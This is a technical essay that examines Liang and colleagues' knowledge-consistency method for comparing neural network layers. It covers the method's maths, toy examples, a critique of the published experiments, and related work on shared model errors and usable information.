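loss = ‖g(x) − x*‖² + λ(p₁² + … + p_K²).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, as in linear regression. Alone, it would not determine which branch carries which content, because even the linear part could pass through a ReLU layer, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The second term penalizes every signal that comes out of a ReLU, but not W₀x. Second-order content passes through two gains, p₂ and p₁. The penalty is meant to make the low-order branches carry as much content as possible.

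The penalty would not work without the division by the standard deviation. If g left out that step, halving p₁ and doubling W₁ would keep the prediction the same but cut the penalty on p₁ to a quarter. With the division, doubling W₁ doubles both h₁ and σ₁, so r₁ stays the same and only p₁ can change the strength of the signal. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) analysed this effect in ordinary networks. Once a network normalises its units, penalising large weights no longer makes the function simpler, though it does change how fast the network learns. A penalty on W₁ or W₂ would therefore not have worked.

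Adding the raw input at every block matters for the same reason. Van Laarhoven notes that in a plain chain of normalised ReLU layers, rescaling a layer's output has no effect on later layers, so the next normalisation would cancel p₂ completely. In g, the next block receives x + p₂r₂, so p₂ sets the strength of the nonlinear signal relative to the raw input. Normalisation divides the whole sum by the same number, which does not change that ratio.

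Liang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, except when reconstructing AlexNet's features, where they used 8 because they considered many of them noisy. The code differs slightly, using 8 to compare differently initialised copies of AlexNet but 0.1 to compare AlexNet with ResNet-34. The effect of λ also depends on how the program computes the error, which matters when reimplementing the method. The formula sums the squared errors over all the units in the target layer. For a 14 by 14 grid with 256 channels, averaging them instead would make the same λ count 50,176 times as much relative to the error.

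### Splitting the prediction by order

After training, the prediction still has to be divided among the branches, which is difficult because the ReLU of a sum generally doesn't equal the sum of the ReLUs. For example, if a unit receives 5 from the raw input and −3 from the second-order signal, its output is ReLU(2) = 2, but applying ReLU to each contribution separately would give 5 + 0 = 5.

Liang and colleagues solve this by recording, for each image, which ReLUs are open (receiving a positive number and passing it on) and which are closed. For that image, each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 if it is open or 0 if it is closed. This is a linear operation, so the contributions 5 and −3 can pass through separately and still add up to 2.

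Let A_k be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each open ReLU in block k and a 0 for each closed one, and let S_k be the diagonal matrix that divides by the standard deviations. Then r_k = A_k S_k h_k. Substituting this into the map with K = 2 and multiplying out gives three components:

x(0) = W₀ x

x(1) = p₁ W₀ A₁ S₁ W₁ x

x(2) = p₁ p₂ W₀ A₁ S₁ W₁ A₂ S₂ W₂ x.

They add up to g(x) exactly. For any K, the target is

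x* = x(0) + x(1) + … + x(K) + x^Δ,

where the remainder x^Δ = x* − g(x) holds the inconsistent features. To compute x(k), a program starts from W_k x and follows the path down to block 0, reusing the recorded states instead of applying the ReLUs again. Liang and colleagues use "k-order consistent" both for x(k) alone and for everything that a map with k nonlinear layers can reconstruct. The second is cumulative, so it includes the lower orders.

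The split relies on the standard result that a ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that produce the same ReLU states. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) derives this by writing the states as diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that depend on the input. Two images can fall in different regions, so x(1) and x(2), unlike x(0), are not linear functions of x over the whole set of images.

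The labels can also be misleading, because the states in A₁ depend on everything that block 1 receives, including the second-order signal. A component labelled first-order can therefore switch on and off in a pattern that a single nonlinear layer could not produce.

### An example with one unit

Take u and |u| from the previous section again, and write x for u. The source is then a single unit x with four equally likely values, and the target is |x|. For now, do not centre the target. Then

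|x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x),

and g can compute this with K = 1. Set W₀ = 1 and W₁ = −1. The hidden unit receives −x, whose standard deviation is 1.58, so it outputs ReLU(−x)/1.58. A gain of p₁ = 3.16 turns this into 2 ReLU(−x).

| | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order component, x(0) = x | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| First-order component, x(1) = 2 ReLU(−x) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.75 |
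| Sum, equal to the target | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

Because x is uncorrelated with |x|, the best linear map explains none of the target's variance. But the zero-order branch outputs x, which has ten times the target's variance, and the first-order component cancels most of that variance. The two components have a covariance of −2.5, so the variance of their sum is 2.5 + 2.75 − 5 = 0.25. The variance of x(0) therefore need not equal the variance that the best linear map explains. The components' variances add up to the prediction's variance only if the components are uncorrelated, which the loss does not require.

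The split isn't unique either. Since |x| also equals −x + 2 ReLU(x), setting W₀ = −1, W₁ = 1 and p₁ = −3.16 in g gives the same loss, but makes the zero-order component −x instead of x.

The penalty can even increase the variance of x(0). With λ = 0.1 and the error averaged over the four inputs, the loss is lowest when W₀ is about 1.17 and p₁ is about 2.56. The gain is smaller than before, but the variance of x(0) rises from 2.5 to 3.4, and the reconstruction is no longer exact. If λ is above 0.5, the loss is lowest when W₀ and p₁ are both zero. The whole target then goes into the remainder, as it would if the networks shared nothing.

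Redundant units make the problem worse. Suppose the source layer stores x twice. It then has two hidden units, which can compute ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x). With weights of 3 and −1 in W₀ and a gain of 1.58, the map gives

3(x + ReLU(−x)) − (x + ReLU(x)) = |x|.

The penalty is a quarter of what it was with one copy, but x(0) is now 2x, with a variance of 10. Even smaller gains work if the weights in W₀ are larger, so the penalty can approach zero while the variance of x(0) grows without limit. Training may stop long before that, and a penalty on W₀ would prevent the unlimited growth. But a large zero-order variance alone is not evidence that a linear map works well.

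A safer way to measure each order is to fit separate maps with zero, one and two nonlinear layers and compare how much variance they explain. In the example, the linear map would explain none of the variance and the map with one nonlinear layer would explain all of it. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020) use a version of this approach for a single network in *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*. They train separate networks of increasing depth to reproduce one of the original network's layers from the input image. The component for each depth is that network's prediction minus the prediction of the next shallower one.

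### What the missing offsets rule out

Liang and colleagues centre the target. In the example, subtracting the mean of 1.5 from |x| gives the values 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The best prediction g can make is then 0.1|x|, which explains only 10% of the variance. Adding a constant offset to the output would raise this to 100%.

More blocks would not help. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves that a ReLU network without offsets whose input is a single number x always reduces to

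w₊ ReLU(x) + w₋ ReLU(−x),

however many layers it has. Its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. The same limit applies to the onion code of the previous section, in which one unit stores three signs. There, g explains a third of the variance for every K, exactly as much as a linear map. With offsets, one sufficiently wide ReLU layer could recover all three signs, since the unit takes only eight different values.

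A related restriction remains for layers with many units. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) notes that the regions in which a ReLU network without offsets is linear are cones that meet at the origin. Multiplying all the source's activations by the same positive number multiplies the prediction by that number, without switching any ReLU on or off. So g cannot learn that a strong version of a pattern means something different from a weak one.

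It is unclear how much this matters for trained image networks. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) constructs a classification problem on which networks with one hidden layer and no offsets have an error rate above 25%, however wide they are. In its experiments, however, such networks classified standard image datasets about as well as networks with offsets. In a wide layer, the sum of many ReLU outputs may also vary so little from image to image that it can act as an offset.

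### What "order" measures

Liang and colleagues call the number of nonlinear layers "just a rough approximation of the difficulty of prediction", since there is no standard way to measure that difficulty. The connection can be loose, because extra width can replace depth. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that two hidden ReLU layers, if wide enough, can compute exactly anything that a deeper ReLU network can. Earlier work had shown that one wide enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. With no limit on width, nothing would have an order above two, and almost everything would be first-order to within a small error.

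However, the extra width can be enormous. A network with four narrow layers can find the largest of ten numbers by comparing them in pairs. One two-layer construction by Brunck and colleagues uses about 929 million terms for the same task, plus more for a remainder. A high order can therefore mean that a function is hard to compute with layers of ordinary width, but then the order depends on the width as well as the function.

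The width of g depends on the source layer, so redundant units in that layer can change the result. The previous section converted (a, b) into (a, ab) with one layer of four ReLUs. With (a, b) as its source, g has only two units in each hidden block, so it cannot reproduce (a, ab) exactly for any K. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their averages are positive unless the outputs are always zero, while a, b and ab all average zero. W₀ would have to cancel the ReLUs' averages, and a 2 by 2 matrix cannot do this and still produce two unrelated outputs. If the source layer contained a second copy of a and b, g would have four units in each hidden block, and K = 1 would be enough. The copies would add no information, but they would move content from the remainder to the first order.

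Ren and colleagues found that width mattered less in practice. They define a component's order as the smallest number of nonlinear layers that can compute it. When they varied the number of channels in the networks they used to measure order, the distribution of orders stayed similar. This test covered one target network and a limited range of widths, so it does not conflict with the proof.

They also found some evidence that the number of layers increases with task difficulty. They trained networks to imitate random networks with 0, 2, 8, 26 or 80 ReLU layers, and the networks with harder tasks generally had more high-order components. They caution that the orders are relative. In theory, a network with D nonlinear layers has no component above order D, but gradient descent usually fails to find a D-layer network that reproduces all its features, so some content appears to have a higher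 order than it really does. The same can happen if g's training stops too early or gets stuck.

The label can also be too high because k counts every ReLU layer on a path, even layers where no ReLU switches on or off. In the example with |x|, let K = 2 and let block 2 supply 2 ReLU(−x), so that block 1 receives |x|. If W₁ is positive, block 1's ReLU always passes its input unchanged. The component labelled first-order is then a multiple of x, and the one labelled second-order needs only one nonlinear layer.

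An order found in this way depends on the width of g, the value of λ and the training, as well as on the source and target layers. Comparing the orders of two pairs of networks makes sense only if these settings are the same or have little effect. The results for AlexNet with λ = 8 are therefore hard to compare, order by order, with those for other networks with λ = 0.1. The choice of K also matters, because a sufficiently powerful map can make almost any two layers look consistent.

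### Interactions between inputs

"Order" has another meaning in research on neural networks, including work by some of the same researchers. Hao Zhang (2020), in *Technical Note*, and Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, study how two parts of an input, such as two patches of an image, jointly affect a network's output. They keep a set S of other patches visible, mask the rest, and calculate

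[v(S with i and j) − v(S with j)] − [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where v is the network's output. This measures how much the presence of patch j changes the effect of patch i. The order m of the interaction is the number of patches in S, and its strength is the average over all sets of that size. With n patches, m runs from 0 to n − 2. Deng and colleagues found that networks represent interactions of middle order more weakly than those of low or high order. This result concerns how much context an interaction needs, and it does not show that networks lack second-order components in the sense of Liang and colleagues.

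*When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) defines order in a third way, as the number of inputs whose joint effect cannot be reduced to the effects of smaller groups. This number can be larger or smaller than the number of nonlinear layers. In the table, a, b and c are independent signs, each +1 or −1.

| Function | ReLU layers needed | Largest number of inputs with a joint effect |
|---|---|---|
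| a + b + c | 0 | 1 (no interaction) |
| Absolute value of x | 1 | 1 (no interaction) |
| ab | 1 | 2 |
| abc | 1 | 3 |
| Largest of three numbers | 2 | 3 |

One layer is enough for abc if the ReLUs have offsets. With s = a + b + c,

abc = s + 2 − 2 ReLU(s + 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 1).

The largest of three numbers also depends on three inputs together, but according to Brunck and colleagues, earlier work proved that no single ReLU layer can compute it exactly.

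## What did the knowledge-consistency experiments show?

Liang and colleagues applied the map g to five convolutional image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. They trained them on photographs of 200 bird species (CUB200-2011), 120 dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) and 20 kinds of object (Pascal VOC 2012), cropping each photograph to the object. The 2020 conference paper used networks and datasets that are small by current standards. Some experiments measure how much of a layer another network can reconstruct, and others replace a layer with its reconstruction and check whether accuracy improves.

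### How much do two training runs share?

Liang and colleagues first trained networks of the same architecture on the same bird photographs from different random initializations. They fitted g with up to two nonlinear layers, then divided the variance of the part g could not reconstruct by the variance of the whole layer, a ratio they call the instability of training. They then split the training photographs into two random halves, trained one network on each half and computed the ratio again.

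For the networks with different random starts, the paper also gives the variance of each component of the prediction. The scale of these variances differs greatly between layers (the total is 613 for AlexNet's fifth layer and 1.1 for VGG-16's last convolutional layer), so the table shows each variance as a percentage of its layer's total.

| Layer | Linear component | First-order | Second-order | Remainder | Reported instability, different starts | Reported instability, different data |
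|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv4 | 82 | 8 | 1.5 | 9 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| AlexNet conv5 | 69 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 11.6 | 15.5 |
| VGG-16 conv4-3 | 81 | 5 | 1.5 | 12 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| VGG-16 conv5-3 | 78 | 3 | 0.4 | 19 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| ResNet-34, last convolution | 19 | 3 | 1 | 78 | 77.6 | 27.5 |

The nonlinear components are small in VGG-16 and ResNet-34, making up about 3% of the variance in VGG-16's last convolutional layer and 4% in ResNet-34's. AlexNet's fifth layer is the exception, at 19%, but Liang and colleagues used a different penalty for AlexNet. When two VGG-16s had much in common, the linear component accounted for most of it. Two nonlinear layers did not recover the rest when two ResNet-34s had little in common.

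As the previous section explained, the linear component's variance is not the variance that the best linear map explains. But the linear component is itself a linear function of the source, so the best linear map must do at least as well. For VGG-16's last convolutional layer, using the linear component alone would leave an error made up of the remainder and the two nonlinear components. If these are uncorrelated, a linear map explains at least 78% of the variance, compared with 81% for the whole of g. In the worst case, where they reinforce one another, it explains at least 56%. For AlexNet's fifth layer, the worst-case minimum is only 9%, so the published figures do not establish how well a linear map would do there.

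In every row, the reported instability equals the remainder's share of the summed variances, to within rounding. This would happen if the components were uncorrelated, which training does not require. It would also happen if Liang and colleagues used the sum as the layer's total variance. In that case, correlations between the components would make the true unexplained share differ from the reported instability.

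Liang and colleagues conclude that shallow layers are more stable than deep ones. The results for AlexNet and VGG-16 support this, though only two layers were compared in each. Liang and colleagues suggest that deep networks overfit when they have too few training images, and therefore learn different things from different random starts. The ResNet-34 results don't fit this explanation. Two ResNet-34s trained on different halves of the data should have overfitted more, but their instability was 27.5%, compared with 77.6% for networks trained on the same full set. The paper does not discuss this discrepancy. The half-data figure comes from a single pair of networks, so it may be a fluke, or the two networks may have shared a random start.

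### Blind spots and unreliable features

The diagnosis experiment compared the weak AlexNet (56.97% accuracy on birds) with the strong ResNet-34 (73.09%) from the first section. Liang and colleagues used AlexNet's last convolutional layer and a ResNet-34 layer with a similar grid size. In the images they show, AlexNet responded mainly to birds' heads, and its blind spots included patterns on the torso. Its unreliable features looked like scattered noise. An earlier version, *Knowledge Isomorphism between Neural Networks* (2019), relied on such images alone. The published version adds two tests of accuracy.

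The first test is meant to show that the blind spots contain useful information. Liang and colleagues used g to predict ResNet-34's features from AlexNet's, then added the blind spots to the prediction. They trained a new classifier with the same architecture as AlexNet's later layers on the result. Accuracy was 16.1 points higher than with AlexNet's own features.

But the blind spots are by definition ResNet-34's features minus the prediction. Adding them back to the prediction gives

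g(x_A) + (x_B − g(x_A)) = x_B,

which is simply ResNet-34's features. AlexNet's features cancel out, so the classifier would have received the same input if x_A had been random numbers. The gain is also almost exactly the difference in accuracy between the two networks, 16.12 points. The test therefore shows that a classifier works better on ResNet-34's features than on AlexNet's, which was already clear. A more informative comparison would have been between classifiers trained on g(x_A) and on x_B, since the difference would show how much accuracy depends on what AlexNet cannot supply.

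In the second test, Liang and colleagues removed the unreliable features from AlexNet's layer by replacing it with g(x_B), its reconstruction from ResNet-34. A new classifier trained on AlexNet's original features reached 60.3%, and one trained on the reconstruction reached 65.6%. The reconstruction also brings in information from ResNet-34, the stronger network.

Suppose, for example, that the correct label is b, which is +1 or −1. The strong network stores b, and the weak one stores w, which equals b for 80% of images and −b for a random 20%. The best linear prediction of w from b is 0.6b, whose sign always gives the correct label. Replacing w with 0.6b raises accuracy from 80% to 100%, but the weak network has not improved. No function of w alone could be right more than 80% of the time, so removing something from w could not produce 0.6b.

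The description of w as b plus noise is accurate, and AlexNet's features may well be noisy in the same way. But separating the noise from the signal required running the better network on every image. The test doesn't show that anyone could find and delete the unreliable features using AlexNet alone, or that the features ResNet-34 cannot reconstruct cause AlexNet's mistakes.

### Do shared features improve accuracy?

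In further experiments, Liang and colleagues trained two networks, A and B, that had the same architecture but different random initializations and performed about equally well. They used A's features to reconstruct B's at one layer, then fine-tuned B's later layers on the reconstruction. They call this feature refinement because they reason that it removes features the two networks do not share. The table gives accuracy on birds, in percent.

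| Network and layer | A's own features | B's own features | Linear component only | Linear and first-order | All three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, conv4-3 | 43.15 | 42.89 | 45.15 | 44.98 | 45.06 |
| VGG-16, conv5-2 | 43.15 | 42.89 | 44.48 | 44.22 | 44.32 |
| ResNet-18 | 34.74 | 35.00 | 38.16 | 38.45 | 38.23 |
| ResNet-34 | 31.05 | 30.46 | 31.49 | 31.76 | 31.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.98 | 31.15 | 30.40 | 31.77 | 31.84 |

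The linear component alone provided essentially all of the gain over the better network in VGG-16 (2.0 and 1.3 points at the two layers) and ResNet-18 (3.2 points). Adding the nonlinear components made VGG-16 slightly worse. In ResNet-50, the linear component alone scored 0.75 points below the better network, and adding the first-order component turned this into a gain of about 0.6 points. ResNet-34 gained 0.4 points from the linear component and 0.9 from all three components.

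This could mean that nonlinear recoding matters more in the deeper networks, but the differences are too small to tell. The bird dataset has 5,794 test images, so an accuracy near 31% has a sampling error of about 0.6 points. Accuracy also varies between training runs, and the paper reports one result for each combination.

The networks in the refinement experiment were far from fully trained. ResNet-34 reached about 31% there but 73.09% in the diagnosis experiment, on the same 200 species. Liang and colleagues used no data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) in either experiment, and they trained the refinement networks from scratch, so the stronger ResNet-34 had probably learned from other images first. Without such pretraining, the deeper ResNets did worse than ResNet-18, which suggests severe overfitting. If so, many ways of simplifying a layer might help.

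### What the controls rule out

Placing g between A's early layers and B's later ones makes the network deeper, which could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to consistency. To control for this, Liang and colleagues trained g without labels and then froze it, along with A and B's early layers, so that only the final classifier learned from the labels. They also fine-tuned the later layers of A and B on their original features, so the baselines received extra training too.

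These controls rule out a gain from fitting additional layers to the labels or from fine-tuning alone, but not from distillation. Since g was trained to predict B's features, which B had learned from the labels, it emphasises whatever in A's layer helps to predict those features. B's training therefore affects the result even though g is not trained on the labels.

Training a network to imitate another of the same architecture can improve accuracy without relying on any theory of shared knowledge. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) describes one proposed explanation, the multi-view hypothesis. Images often contain several features that would each identify the object, and one network learns only some of them. A network trained to imitate it learns those features and picks up others by itself. Refinement differs in that g can use only A's features, but it also combines the results of two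 training runs. The knowledge-consistency paper therefore lacks a fair baseline, which would be either an average of A's and B's predictions or a network distilled from both in the ordinary way.

Ren and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original paper, reported a result that makes the distillation explanation more plausible. They trained a network with seven ReLU layers to imitate one layer of a ResNet from the input image, then replaced that layer's features with the imitated ones. This raised the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10. No second network had learned the task independently, so the gain cannot have come from keeping only the features that two networks share. However, a similar seven-layer network distilled from a ResNet-32 was 3.48 points less accurate than that ResNet on test images.

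Refinement supports the idea of removing noise better than the second diagnosis test does. The reconstruction g(x_A) is a function of A's features alone, so it cannot contain information that A lacks, and any improvement over A must come from making information A already has easier for a classifier to use. It remains unclear whether the improvement depends on B sharing that information. Reconstructing A's features from A itself, with the same penalty and training, would have been a useful control.

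### Removing features meant for other tasks

The largest gains came from networks trained on a broad task and then adapted to part of it. In the first experiment of this kind, Liang and colleagues trained two networks on all 20 object classes of Pascal VOC. They used one to reconstruct the other's features on images of six animals, then trained an animal classifier on the reconstruction. In the other two experiments, the original networks had learned all 320 bird species and dog breeds, and the new classifier classified only the bird species or only the dog breeds. The table gives the accuracy of the better original network, then the accuracy with all three components.

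| Network and layer | Six animals | Bird species | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 conv4-3 | 51.55 → 59.38 | 45.93 → 47.50 | 15.19 → 16.53 |
| VGG-16 conv5-2 | 51.55 → 60.18 | 45.93 → 46.65 | 15.19 → 16.70 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.65 → 53.52 | 32.02 → 38.02 | 14.28 → 16.17 |
| ResNet-34 | 39.42 → 49.98 | 30.91 → 33.98 | 12.96 → 14.21 |

All twelve results are improvements, and the gain of almost 16 points for ResNet-18 on animals is too large to be noise. Liang and colleagues attribute the gains to removing features that the networks had learned for other categories. But A and B had both trained on those categories. If both learned to recognise wheels, for example, and some animal photographs trigger their wheel features, g would keep those features as consistent. The method separates features by task only in that g is given only images from the new task.

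Reduced overfitting, which Liang and colleagues also mention, explains the results at least as well. The six-animal classifiers started at accuracies of 36% to 52%, compared with about 17% for guessing, which left plenty of room for improvement. Liang and colleagues report only the sum of the three components for these experiments, so the results do not show whether the nonlinear components contributed.

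### Compression, distillation and different tasks

Liang and colleagues also used g to study what a network loses through compression. They trained a VGG-16 on bird images, removed different proportions of its weights, and reconstructed the original's features from those of each compressed version. The remainder, which could not be reconstructed, represents what compression discarded. Networks with a smaller remainder were more accurate, and with 93.3% of the weights removed, the discarded features looked like noise and minor details.

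Measuring the effect of compression is a natural use of the method, because the original network provides a clear standard for the compressed one. It may not require a nonlinear map, though, because a compressed network usually keeps the original's units. Subtracting one network's activations from the other's might measure the change equally well, but the experiment does not compare the two approaches.

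Liang and colleagues also tested born-again networks, which Furlanello and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each new network has the same architecture as its predecessor and learns from both the labels and the predecessor's outputs, which often improves accuracy. Liang and colleagues trained four new generations of VGG-16 and used each earlier network to reconstruct the newest one's features. The part that could not be reconstructed shrank over the generations, which they took as evidence that each generation had richer knowledge than the one before.

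The remainder could shrink without any such enrichment. Each network imitates the one before it, so we would expect later networks to resemble the newest one more than earlier networks do. Suppose each generation kept 90% of its predecessor's variance and replaced the other 10% with something new and useless. The first network would then explain 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the fifth's variance, and the fourth would explain 90%. The remainder would fall from 34% to 10%, although no generation contained more knowledge than another. Comparing every generation with a separate, strong network would avoid this problem.

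The last experiment paired a VGG-16 that classified birds and dogs into 320 species and breeds with one that only distinguished birds from dogs. The first network could reconstruct more of the second's features than vice versa, as expected if the harder task requires more detailed features. The published evidence consists of example feature maps, with no overall measurement.

### Are shared features reliable?

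Most of these applications assume that the features two networks share are reliable and the others are mostly noise. Ren and colleagues tested this assumption more directly. They defined reliable features as those shared by the network under study and two accurate reference networks. Each network's reliable features had to reconstruct the others' through linear maps. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on more images had a larger share of reliable features.

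The experiments also used the shares of reliable and unreliable features, divided by complexity into eight numbers, to predict accuracy. For 25 networks trained on between 200 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 2.73 percentage points, while the accuracies ranged from about 29% to 73%. The number of training images explains most of that range. Predicting each network's accuracy as the average of the other four trained on the same number of images gives an error of only about 1.3 points, so the reliable share could simply reflect how much training data a network had. The predictions for birds and dogs are hard to interpret because they fitted eight weights and a constant to just 11 networks at a time.

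Networks are also likely to share bad features. If a shortcut predicts the training labels, networks with different random starts can all learn it. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how strongly image classifiers' accuracy on each class depends on misleading cues. When accuracy on a class depended heavily on these cues in one network, it usually did in others too, with an average r² of 0.69 between pairs of networks.

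*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a simple case in which the true label depends on two signs, as ab does in the earlier example, and a simpler feature is only correlated with the label. When that correlation is as strong as possible, the simpler feature comes to dominate during training and suppresses the true one. Two networks trained on such data should therefore share the shortcut, which would count as consistent under g.

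Language models also make shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

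In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so the majority vote discarded some correct answers. These studies compare outputs rather than hidden features, and some wrong options are attractive to anyone, but the results still show that agreement between networks is weak evidence of correctness.

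Dismissing a feature because only one network has it is also a mistake. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020), which introduced the multi-view hypothesis, found that ten separately trained ResNet-34s recognised cars in different ways. In the paper's thought experiment, each class has two identifying features. Both appear in 80% of images, and only one appears in the other 20%.

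Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 according to the class, or 0 if it is missing. Exactly one feature is missing in 20% of images, each equally often, and both are present in the rest. One network stores only the first feature, and another stores only the second. Both features are valid, and they may come from different parts of the image, such as a car's wheels and its windows. A linear map from the first network's feature to the second's explains 0.8² / 0.9², or 79%, of the variance, because the features usually occur together. The remaining 21% looks unreliable, but part of it comes from images in which the second network's feature identifies the class and the first network's is missing.

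*Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede et al., 2023) looked for such complementary knowledge in 466 pairs of ImageNet classifiers. Even when one network was up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the other, the images that only the weaker network classified correctly made up about 2% of the test set. For ResNet-50s with random weights, the figure was 0.03%. The images that only the weaker network got right were concentrated in a few classes, often related in meaning.

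Some of the 2% could be lucky guesses between similar classes, but Roth and colleagues also showed that the stronger network could learn from the weaker one. They trained it to imitate the weaker network on images where the weaker network gave the correct class a higher probability, and to preserve its own earlier outputs on the rest. Across all the pairs they tried, with both weaker and stronger teachers, the share in which the learning network improved rose from 32.5% with ordinary distillation to 92.5%. Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that strong language models trained on weaker models' answers improved more when the two had made different mistakes.

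These results suggest that the parts of AlexNet's features that ResNet-34 cannot reconstruct are not all flaws. Some may be noise, as the published images suggest, but identifying which ones requires testing the features themselves. One could delete each part from the layer and measure the effect on AlexNet's accuracy, without adding anything from ResNet-34.

### Replications and later uses

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of these experiments, and no version of g appears to exist for transformers or language models. The closest follow-up is the work of Ren and colleagues, which mainly studies one network at a time. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (Cheng, 2020), from the same research group, again examines why distillation works, but it measures the visual concepts in a layer without reconstructing the layer from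 another network.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear maps between language models without splitting the prediction by order. Each model had learned a different language, and the maps were fitted on sentences and their translations. Averaged over 72 directions, the squared error was 2.258 with no map, 0.689 with a rotation, 0.439 with an affine map and 0.456 with a small nonlinear network. The nonlinear map was slightly worse than the affine one, even though it could represent more functions. The rotation had a larger error than either, but it was the best at finding the correct translation, succeeding 88.7% of the time on the standard test.

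This agrees with the small nonlinear components in VGG-16 and ResNet-34, though a different nonlinear map or more data might have given a better fit. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) uses only affine maps between language models, because a sufficiently flexible map could make even incompatible representations match.

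## How powerful may the map be before similarity means nothing?

Making a map more powerful can only raise the best score it can achieve, and with no limit on its power, almost any two representations match. One reason is memorisation. Suppose N inputs all have different activations in the source layer. There is then a direction along which the inputs have different positions, t₁ < t₂ < … < t_N. A map with one layer of N − 1 ReLUs, if they have offsets, can reproduce any target from these positions:

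g(t) = y₁ + c₁ ReLU(t − t₁) + … + c_{N−1} ReLU(t − t_{N−1}).

Here y₁ is the target for the input at t₁. The formula describes a path of straight segments, and each c bends the path so that it reaches the next input's target. On these inputs R² is exactly 1, even if the targets are random numbers.

Scoring the map on new inputs exposes memorisation, but a sufficiently powerful map can do well on new inputs too. If network A's layer still determines the image, a map could reconstruct the image from A's activations and then apply network B's early layers to it. The map would predict B's activations exactly for every image, so R² would be 1. R² would also be 1 if A had random weights, as long as different images gave different activations.

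Kornblith and colleagues object to mutual information on similar grounds. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one variable from another by any method, so no invertible change to either variable affects it. They point out that a layer shares at least as much mutual information with the input as with any layer of another network, so by this measure it would be at least as similar to the raw pixels as to its counterpart in another network. In a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the total information in the input, so the first layer would be as similar to the last as to the second.

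### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that depends on what an observer can compute. The observer tries to predict Y from X using only the maps in a predictive family V. Each map f assigns a probability to every possible Y, and the observer's uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any map in V achieves:

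H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y).

Usable information is the amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty without X. The family must allow the observer to ignore X, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible map, usable information is the same as mutual information.

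Explained variance is another special case of usable information. Suppose each map predicts a bell curve centred on φ(x), with a variance of ½ in every direction. The surprise is then ‖y − φ(x)‖² plus a constant. Without X, the best prediction is the mean of Y, so H_V(Y) is the variance of Y plus the same constant. The usable information is therefore the variance that the best φ explains, and dividing it by the total variance gives R². Xu and colleagues prove this for linear φ, but the same algebra also works for maps with nonlinear layers.

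Processing a variable can never increase its mutual information with anything else, but it can increase usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, because unlimited computation could break the code. A reader with limited computation can use only the plain text. Similarly, a linear observer who sees (a, b) has no usable information about ab until an earlier step multiplies a by b. A linear readout can use far more information about the label from a trained network's last layer than from the pixels, even though the last layer cannot contain more of it.

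Restricting the family also makes the score easier to estimate. With N inputs, Xu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

4ℜ_N + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / N).

B limits the size of the log-probabilities, and ℜ_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can match random signs attached to the N inputs. For simple families, ℜ_N typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many inputs halve the error. ℜ_N does not shrink for a family that can memorise all N inputs, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Ordered V-information Growth* reports that estimates are too high even when the maps are shallow networks.

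### Similarity relative to a family of maps

Almudévar and Ortega use this framework to interpret R² as similarity relative to a predictive family. Because a larger family never lowers the score, two representations can be different under a linear family and identical under a nonlinear one, and both results are correct. Almudévar and Ortega reject a universal index and let researchers choose the family that suits their purpose.

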